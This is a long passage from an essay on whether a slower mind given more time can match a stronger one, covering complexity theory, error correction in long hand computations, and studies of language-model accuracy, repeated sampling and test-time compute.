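Quantum computers are probably an exception to the thesis. Describing a thousand quantum particles of the simplest kind takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. A clerk could reuse the same paper instead of writing all the numbers down, but the known general methods would still take exponential time. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits an *n*-digit number into its prime factors in polynomial time. The fastest method Aaronson knew of for ordinary computers takes about 2 to the power *n*^(1/3) steps.

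Aaronson's conjecture about understanding slowed-down AIs put the slowdown factor, *k*, at something like 10²⁰. If an AI did much of its thinking on a large quantum computer, *k* might have to be vastly larger, and it would grow with the size of the problem. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't match the speed of quantum ones, and people can build quantum computers too.

### More time always solves more

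In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem. It implies, for example, that some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps, but no method can solve them in *n*².

The proof resembles Legg's construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor. A machine, M, takes the code of another program as input, simulates that program running on its own code for *n*² steps, and gives the opposite answer. The simulation takes extra time, but *n*³ steps are enough for sufficiently long inputs. Any program that always finishes within *n*² steps must give a different answer from M on at least one input, so no such program can compute what M computes.

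Aaronson's ceiling on computing power therefore exists only when time is unlimited. When time is limited, a sufficiently large increase in the limit always makes new problems solvable. A mind that can take a trillion steps before a deadline can solve problems that a mind limited to a million steps can't.

The theorem also limits how far cleverness can replace speed, because it implies that some problems take any mind exponential time. One is deciding who wins from a given position in a version of chess with boards of any size and games of any length. Beyond some board size, no mind will be able to do this for every position.

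### Finding and checking

You can usually check a completed Sudoku much faster than you can solve one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it could efficiently check. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could compose one. Nearly all complexity theorists think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

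Turing had shown that no method can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine can do this by trying every string up to that length. But with *n* = 1,000 and only two symbols, that could mean trying more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished. Gödel thought that if a machine needed only about *n*² steps, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

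Finding a proof can take much more work than checking it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars to find its Navier–Stokes proof. A proof-checker can confirm a proof like that without repeating the search.

A weak mind can sometimes rely on a much stronger one without trusting it, and may not even need a proof it can read. Aaronson describes a game between King Arthur and Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power. Merlin claims that two networks of 10,000 points are different, meaning that you can't turn one into the other by relabelling its points. Arthur secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. Merlin can always tell if the networks differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is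 about one in a million.

Arthur ends up convinced, but he has no idea *why* the networks differ.

### Greater speed and better methods

Suppose two minds can each spend 2⁵⁰ steps on a problem, which takes about thirteen days at a billion steps a second. The first tries every possibility, which takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, so it can solve problems up to *n* = 50. The second uses a method that takes 1.3ⁿ steps and can reach about *n* = 132. The table shows how these limits change if each mind becomes a million times faster, and includes a polynomial method for comparison.

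| Steps needed | Largest *n* with 2⁵⁰ steps | Largest *n* when a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 70 |
| 1.3ⁿ | about 132 | about 185 |
| *n*³ | about 104,000 | about 10 million |

A million is about 2²⁰, so the speedup adds only twenty to the problem size the first mind can handle. That mind would have to become about 5 × 10²⁴ times faster to reach 132 through speed alone. The same speedup lets the mind with the polynomial method handle problems a hundred times larger than before.

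Differences like these fit the LessWrong reading group's point that a better algorithm can abruptly shorten some tasks, whereas extra speed shortens all tasks smoothly. One example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For decades, fast methods guaranteed only about half of the maximum. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found one that guarantees about 88 per cent. Their method gets within 15 per cent of the best answer in polynomial time, which had seemed to need exponential time in the worst case.

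A defender of the reduction claim can answer that a better algorithm only saves time, because a mind that tries everything will eventually get the same answers. Speed can also produce what looks like quality, as when a wasteful clinical trial matches a well-designed one by enrolling more patients.

This is correct, but no fixed speedup can replace the better method. At *n* = 50, trying everything takes about two billion times as long as the 1.3ⁿ method, and at *n* = 200 about 3 × 10³⁷ times as long. A mind that tries everything would need a faster brain for every larger problem to keep up with a mind that knows the better method. If these two minds differ "only in time", then so do any two minds that both finish eventually, whatever methods they use.

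People sometimes have a better method than a computer program does. If you put 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. You can write the opposite claim, that every pigeon gets its own hole, as a formula and have a computer check whether it can be true. Many programs will try one placement after another, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to settle the question. A child who can count sees at once that the claim is false, without thinking any faster than the computer. Programmers can give a computer the counting method too, but someone has to think of it first.

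### Old programs on new computers

The pigeon problem is an example of satisfiability, or SAT, where you have to decide whether some choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. It also has many practical uses, so programmers have spent decades improving SAT solvers.

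*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the effects of better programs and better computers. The study ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 and solvers from 2016 and 2019 on both a 1999 machine with a 467-megahertz processor and a 2019 machine. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
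|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Old solvers on the new computer solved 80 problems on average, while new solvers on the old computer solved 94. Both groups solved 124 if you count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

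New hardware and new programs together improved results by about twice the sum of their separate effects. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27, new programs alone added 41, and both together added 138. The faster computer also helped some programs more than others, with siege solving 56 more problems on it and Grasp three more.

The result might be different with other problems or a longer time limit. The comparison was also imperfect because programmers design solvers for the computers of their day. MapleSat19 won a major competition in 2019, yet on the 1999 machine it solved fewer problems than siege did on the new one. After this experiment, it is still hard to treat method as minor compared with speed.

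### Algorithmic progress in AI

AI researchers often express better algorithms as savings in computing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of computing needed to reach a given performance has fallen about three- to sixfold a year, while computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a wider range for the yearly reduction, from 3- to 60-fold.

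A single rate like this treats a better algorithm as if it were a faster computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this can be misleading. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer features from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same standard. Together, the features they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

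Most of the remaining explained progress came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. As with 2ⁿ and 1.3ⁿ, the advantage grows with the size of the job, so no single number describes it. However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

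*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and measures this judgement partly by how much computing it saves. On that measure, GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, significantly better than human experts. Computing saved doesn't show how good the final result was, so the study needed a second measure for that. It also found that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Extra time would help only if the model thought to use it for that purpose.

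In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do a certain share of research tasks, people do the rest, and progress requires both. With the model's main settings, unlimited AI speed on half the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half.

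These figures show how much a few missing abilities could matter. But they depend on the model's assumption that AI can't do the remaining tasks at any speed, which a believer in the reduction claim would dispute.

### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a famous conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT must take at least *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than 1.

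OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. A research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. For large enough problems, that running time is therefore smaller than 1.3ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ and every other function of the form *c*ⁿ with *c* > 1.

The inputs that count as "large enough" can be very large. Stefan Szeider, one of the three researchers behind the SAT experiment, found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer will ever hold a problem on which this algorithm saves any time.

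So a method can be better in the theorists' sense and make no practical difference. Bostrom's test of finite memory and reasonable time is stricter. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP. But the refutation is a good reason to be careful with arguments that no mind will ever do something when those arguments rest on an unproved limit.

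### Does complexity hold back superior minds too?

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that complexity makes a sudden explosion of intelligence very unlikely. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a related argument that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, leaving people plenty of work.

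Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists the assumptions behind arguments that computational complexity limits AI. Most important problems would have to be so hard that anyone can solve only small cases. The best mind could then solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Its rewards for doing so would have to be only slightly greater, and that advantage would have to add up to little over time. Branwen thinks each of these assumptions is doubtful or false.

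Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but an approximate answer, or an exact answer to a particular case, is often enough. The travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch used as an example of something we can explain but not always solve, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Yet researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1.9 million cities, they found a route at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest.

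A small advantage can also have large effects. Branwen calculates from their ratings that the chess program Komodo would win about 94 per cent of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his best, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Branwen makes a similar point about brains. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously eleven times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Humans took over the planet even though the returns on extra neurons seem to have kept diminishing from mouse to human.

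Naam's AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. Myhrvold thought computational hardness would protect mathematicians, but chess and Go, his examples of what computers do well, are hard in the same way.

These replies work well against the claim that complexity must keep a superior mind's advantage small. They don't show that the advantage will be large, and the objection holds for some problems. If the only way to break a code is to try every key, even a much faster mind can break codes with only slightly longer keys. To do better, it would need a method that exploits a weakness in the code.

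Branwen thinks Turing completeness is also a poor guide to what minds can do. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant.

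## Errors in long computations done by hand

A clerk who spent 32,000 years computing one word-piece of a language model's reply would have to get about 10¹¹ steps right. The second premise of the reduction claim assumes a person who makes no errors, but no such person exists.

A single slip can ruin a computation. The six-row machine that adds one to a binary number should turn 1011 into 1100. But if the clerk misreads the last digit as 0 on the sixth step, he will follow the row for 0, write 1 and stop. The tape will still hold 1011, so eleven plus one comes out as eleven. Nothing on the tape shows the mistake, because 1011 is a valid binary number.

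### Are people too inaccurate?

In the LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, one side argued that people are too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine at all. Someone who had worked through a Turing machine in a class expected even a massive team to struggle, and cited double-entry bookkeeping as an example of how slow and error-prone such work is.

A participant on the other side replied that even if people got 5 per cent of all operations wrong, they could arrange the work so that the result came out right. The same participant thought this would also be possible with worse patterns of error. For example, a clerk might produce nonsense, usually briefly but occasionally for a very long time, or he might get certain types of operation wrong however often he tried.

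The bookkeeping example supports both sides. Bookkeepers make many mistakes, but they catch many of them by entering every transaction in two accounts and checking that the totals agree. This check doesn't catch a transaction that somebody forgot to enter.

### William Shanks and the 528th digit

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north of England, began calculating pi in 1850 and eventually published 707 decimal places. He used a formula from 1706:

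π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

where arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − *x*⁷/7 + …

The arithmetic is no harder than long division, but there is a lot of it. American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014) reports that Shanks worked out 506 terms of the first series, each to 709 places. Adding just the positive terms in one go would have required a sheet of paper two metres wide and one metre high.

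William Shanks's value of pi is wrong from the 528th place onwards. The most likely cause is that he left out a single 0 when he extended one of the terms in 1853. The digits of that term repeat every 210 places, so he only had to copy them at that point. In 1873 he added another hundred places to the result, and those were wrong too. Nobody noticed the error until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi with a mechanical desk calculator.

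Shanks's old teacher, William Rutherford, had confirmed the first 440 decimal places, and according to the University of St Andrews, the first 500 were checked independently. The mistakes began just after the checked places.

The slips also came close together. By a rough count of the digits in his two series, Shanks had to work out about 40,000 digits to get from 440 places to 530, and about as many again to get from 530 to 607. The first stretch contains no known slips apart from misprints and a discrepancy in the last two digits that may be due to rounding. The second contains at least four, all from March or April 1853. If slips came at a steady rate, all four would fall in the second stretch only one time in sixteen. American Scientist suggests that Shanks may have been hurrying to publish his book, or that his eyesight may have been worsening at 41.

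### The Mathematical Tables Project

Organised groups did better. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, which created jobs for unemployed Americans, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. At its height the project employed about 450 human computers, most of whom NIST's *Prehistory* describes as unskilled. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch and her planning committee broke each calculation into simple operations on worksheets. Most computers only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two divided.

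The human computers didn't understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall explained that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had to add a black number to a red one passed the sheet to another group. Some of them later did calculations for the Manhattan Project without knowing what the numbers were for. They were about as close as real people have come to Turing's clerk, who follows rules without needing to understand them.

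The project's leaders had several ways to catch mistakes, including differencing. *Checking by Differences—I* (1950) explains how this method can both detect and locate a "blunder" in a table. The table below lists the squares of the numbers from 1 to 8, with one mistake.

| Number | Square as recorded | Increase | Change in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
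| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 49 | 13 | 3 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 | 2 |

The last column should contain only 2s, but it has 3, 0, 3, which is too high by one, too low by two and too high by one. An isolated mistake always leaves this pattern. The 0 comes from the squares of 4, 5 and 6, so the square of 5 is wrong, and it is too large by one. The checker finds the mistake with a few subtractions, without squaring anything.

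Logarithms also change smoothly from one number to the next, so differencing works for them. In the project's four-volume table of natural logarithms, the staff calculated the values to 20 places and applied differencing tests, then rounded them to 16 places and tested them again. They also added the values in groups of ten and compared the totals between volumes. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, reports that the staff compared most of the values, about 80,000 logarithms, with an independent British table and found no errors in either.

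This record describes the finished table, after the checks had removed any mistakes the human computers made. It shows that people who make mistakes can produce long calculations without any, at least when the results are easy to check. The symbols on a Turing machine's tape usually don't vary smoothly, so a clerk running an arbitrary program can't rely on differencing, but he can always repeat his work.

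### How errors add up

Suppose a clerk gets each step wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that he gets *N* steps right in a row is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a person computing by hand makes one mistake in a thousand steps, their chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. Doing the whole computation nine times and comparing the answers wouldn't help, because all nine would almost certainly be wrong. They would need about 22,000 attempts, on average, to get one right.

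Repeating each step before going on to the next works much better. If he does every step three times and takes the majority answer, a step goes wrong only if at least two of the three attempts do. The probability of that is about 3*p*², or three in a million, so his chance of success over 10,000 steps rises to about 97 per cent. With nine attempts per step, at least five have to go wrong. There are 126 ways to choose five attempts out of nine, so the probability is about 126*p*⁵, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹³.

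The table shows the chance of getting every step right. The middle column is for one word-piece from the language model, and the last is for one second of computation by the chip used in the estimate of 10²⁰ for Aaronson's *k*.

| Attempts at each step | 10⁴ steps | 10¹¹ steps | 10²⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 97% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
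| 9 | over 99.99% | 99% | practically 0 |
| 17 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The last job is a billion times longer than the one before it but needs only about twice as many attempts at each step. Even the reading group's clerk, who gets 5 per cent of his operations wrong, would have a 99 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly if he did each one thirteen times. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers to a step agree. If they differ, they are easier to outvote.

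### When the person counting the votes makes mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the person comparing the answers never makes a mistake. If that person also slips once in a thousand steps, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error falls back to about 0.005 per cent, however many times the clerk repeats his work.

John von Neumann addressed this problem in his 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He assumed that any component of a machine could fail, including those that take the votes, so he never let the computation depend on a single vote.

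Three clerks can use a simple version of his idea. Each keeps his own copy of the tape. At every step, each clerk compares all three copies, accepts the majority version, and works out the next step on his own. If one clerk miscounts or writes the wrong symbol, only his copy is wrong, and at the next step all three clerks will follow the other two copies. The computation fails only if two clerks make an error at the same step. If each clerk makes an error in one step in a thousand, counting errors in the vote, the group again has about a 97 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

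Von Neumann's design replaced each wire in a machine with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. At any moment, some of them will carry the wrong value. After each operation, the machine shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, so that if most wires in a bundle agree, even more of them agree afterwards. Large enough bundles can make the machine as reliable as you like, provided the components don't fail so often that they add errors faster than this step removes them. In one version of the design, the limit was about one failure in a hundred operations. The reading group's rate of 5 per cent would have been too high for that version, though later mathematicians found designs that tolerate higher rates.

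### Mistakes that aren't independent

All of these results assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. But a clerk who misreads a rule on his first attempt will probably misread it the same way on the next eight.

Suppose that someone computing by hand makes the same mistake every time he tries a particular step, and that this happens on average for one step in 10,000. Repeating each step and taking the most common answer removes his random slips but not these mistakes. However often he repeats the steps, his chance of getting through 10,000 of them correctly is at most about 37 per cent, and for 100,000 steps it is at most about 0.005 per cent.

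It helps to give the repetitions to different people, or to do a step in a different way, such as checking a subtraction by adding. A Turing machine also has a finite table, so someone could test the clerk on every row before he starts. That would answer the reading group's example of a person who always gets certain types of operation wrong. The test wouldn't help if he misread a symbol only when it followed a long row of similar ones.

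Fatigue also makes mistakes cluster, as Shanks's mistakes may have. If a clerk makes all nine attempts late on the same evening, he may get most of them wrong.

Over long periods, illness and death matter more than slips. The logarithms in the 1941 table started from an eighteenth-century table by Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant who had spent six years on it. Illness kept him from calculating six of the values, which appeared only in a later publication. A job that takes 32,000 years would need 400 people in succession, each working without sleep for eighty years. With nine attempts at each step, the job would take nearly 290,000 years, almost as long as our species has existed. Turing's method of leaving a note for the next clerk makes this possible in principle, but an institution would then be doing the computation rather than a single person.

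The institution would also have to preserve its records. The weights of the language model in the earlier estimate fill 80 million pages. If archivists inspected them once a century, and each page had one chance in a thousand of becoming unreadable between inspections, then with three copies of each page they would expect to lose about 26 pages permanently in 32,000 years. With five copies, the chance of losing even one page would be about one in 40,000, as long as the copies were in different places and no war or fire destroyed them all.

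### Language models as clerks

AI researchers have had a similar argument about language models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a larger disc may never go on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs to another peg takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limitation.

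Critics replied that the test had confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that some answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It also pointed out that a solution's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, but two simple rules generate them all. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted that the models wrote less as the puzzles became very large, possibly because a full answer wouldn't have fitted. It therefore split the puzzle into smaller ones to test Gemini 2.5 Pro.

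Output limits weren't the only problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked it to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first total right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being right after fifteen words.

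If the error rate had stayed constant, the longest task a model could complete with probability *s* would have been

*N* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *p*)

A model that makes one error in a hundred steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that makes one in a thousand has an even chance of completing 693. Small gains in accuracy can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks. These figures assume a constant error rate, but the rate rose as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and larger models had the same weakness. The researchers contrast this with people, who usually get better with practice, though Shanks shows that people can also get worse.

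Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. The best of them, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go and get the right total at least 80 per cent of the time, which works out at about one error in 10,000 steps. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4, could add up 432 numbers with the same accuracy.

### A million moves without an error

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did for language models what Blanch's committee had done for human computers. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request was for one move and contained only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the discs, so earlier mistakes and long transcripts couldn't confuse the model.

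The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is wrong with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree, the chance that the wrong one wins is about

(*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ

The error rate was around one in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three gives a 99.9 per cent chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. They show that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

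The paper also reports that mistakes weren't fully independent. The system threw away any response that was too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model had become confused. Without that rule, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than chance would explain. Move 10,241 took eighteen rounds of voting. In two of the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model had read the list of discs on one peg from the wrong end, so it took the bottom disc for the top one. The right answer won because it was still the most common. If the model had made that mistake more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

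This may be why voting helped little when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma 3. The model often couldn't do the steps without writing out its working, and asking such a model again mostly produces more wrong answers.

Working on each move in isolation also has a disadvantage, because someone who sees only the current position cannot tell that an earlier move was wrong and will carry on from it, as Shanks did in 1873. *LEAD* (2026) calls this the "no-recovery bottleneck" and studies it with the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The method it aims to improve on gives the model one position at a time and asks for one move, much as Meyerson and colleagues did.

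### A barrier or a cost?

Error is a barrier for a person working alone. Nobody has ever done 10¹¹ steps by hand without a mistake, and nobody will live long enough to try. An organised group whose mistakes are mostly independent can overcome them by repeating the work, which adds little to the existing slowdown. A clerk who has to do everything seventeen times is seventeen times slower, which hardly matters if the work is already slower by a factor of 10²⁰. A defender of the reduction claim can therefore assume a well-run computing office instead of a person who never makes errors.

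The office needs someone to run it, though. The Mathematical Tables Project's computers were accurate because Blanch and her colleagues had worked out which checks would catch their mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues likewise chose the size of the steps and gave the model a strategy for the whole puzzle. People who could follow instructions well might never have thought of these arrangements, so whoever designed the office supplies some of the quality that the clerk seemed to lack.

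One participant in the reading group argued that error rates are a fundamental part of intelligence, and mentioned health care and driving. Extra speed can make up for errors in a sum on paper, because the sum stays the same and the clerk can repeat it and keep the most common answer. A surgeon can't correct errors this way, because an operation changes the patient.

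## How far extra time makes up for a weaker AI model

The reduction claim implies that a weaker mind can match a stronger one given enough extra time. People don't live long enough for a thousand-year test, but researchers can give a weak AI model ten thousand attempts at a problem and compare it with a strong model that gets one. If the strong model is only faster, the weak one should take longer by about the same factor on every task, and its score should keep rising with more attempts until it matches the strong model's.

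### Training and answering

A language model takes computation to train, which sets its weights before anyone uses it, and more computation to answer each question. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* word-pieces of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, and writing one word-piece takes about 2 × *N*. Training a model with ten billion weights on a trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations, as many as writing three billion answers of a thousand word-pieces, at 2 × 10¹³ operations each.

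A model can use extra computation on an answer by writing out longer reasoning, revising what it has written, making several separate attempts or exploring a tree of possible next steps. The exchange rate between training and answering is how many times more computation each answer needs to make up for, say, a tenfold cut in training computation.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this rate for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using AlphaZero's method of learning from games against itself, and saved copies of each as it improved. To choose a move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of that tree from 1 to 512 positions.

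On the largest board, a program with a tenth of the training needed about fifteen times as much computation per move to play equally well. Jones had thought computation during play took far fewer resources than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. The likely reason is that training has to prepare a network for every position that could arise, while a search only has to handle the current position.

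Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search tree grew, so extra search helped a lot over some range and then much less. The program relied on the network's own evaluations of unfinished games, with no outside check on which moves were good, so a network that evaluates positions poorly will often search the wrong moves. Searching every possible game to its end would give perfect play without these evaluations, but it would take vastly more than 512 positions.

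Another of Jones's results fits the reduction claim better. A program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number for each unit of computation and the highest number won. Jones suggests that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its computation. If that is right, a better player is just one with a larger pool, but Jones admits that the match could be a coincidence.

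### Ten thousand attempts

The crudest way to use extra time is to keep starting again. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models make up to 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

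1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, on average, has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If it succeeds only once in ten thousand, the chance is 2.5 per cent.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, school competition maths | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
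| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The 56 per cent beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43 per cent. Repeated attempts by a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt by a stronger one. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the software problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

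Brown and colleagues plotted coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. They found that models from the same family usually had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly fixed multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage, as we'd expect if the stronger model were only faster. This is good evidence for the reduction claim, at least within a family of similar models.

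The Pythia models scored zero on programming contests, which doesn't fit that pattern. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. The models might succeed after 10²⁰ attempts, but they would be little better than a blind search, and most of the credit would belong to whoever recognised the answer.

Automatic tests could pick out the right answers to the programming tasks, but the maths problems had no comparable check outside the experiment. The model Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of the maths problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4 per cent within 10,000. Majority voting and scoring by a second model were among the methods tried for choosing one of its answers, but over the same range the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Voting got a small model through a million moves of the Tower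 of Hanoi because the right move was nearly always the most common answer, but it will not select a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

Automatic tests are sometimes wrong too. Brown and colleagues checked 122 contest problems with known correct solutions, and the tests for 35 of the problems rejected at least one correct solution.

### When thinking longer beats a larger model

A model that starts from scratch each time can't build on what was good in its last attempt. To use the time better, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers to competition maths problems, and trained another model to judge each step of a solution. They needed this training because the models of the time were bad at correcting themselves when simply asked to. Even after it, the revising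 model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones by revising them again, so it needed a way to choose among its versions.

Snell and colleagues then compared the model with one about fourteen times larger that answered without extra thinking. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total computation for training and answering. If the larger model has *M* times as many weights and both train on the same text, the smaller one can use

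*M* + 3 × (*D* / *A*) × (*M* − 1)

times its usual computation on each answer, where *D* is the number of word-pieces in training and *A* is the number it will write in all its answers. The 3 is there because training takes three times as many operations per word-piece as answering. With *M* = 14, the three workloads they considered give the smaller model these allowances:

| Word-pieces written per word-piece of training (*A* / *D*) | Computation allowed per answer |
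|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

The smaller model generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions, especially when it had few answers to write and could spend a lot of time on each. On the hardest questions, which were those the smaller model got right least often in 2,048 attempts, extra time helped very little and the larger model usually did better. Extra time was therefore most useful on questions the smaller model could already answer fairly often.

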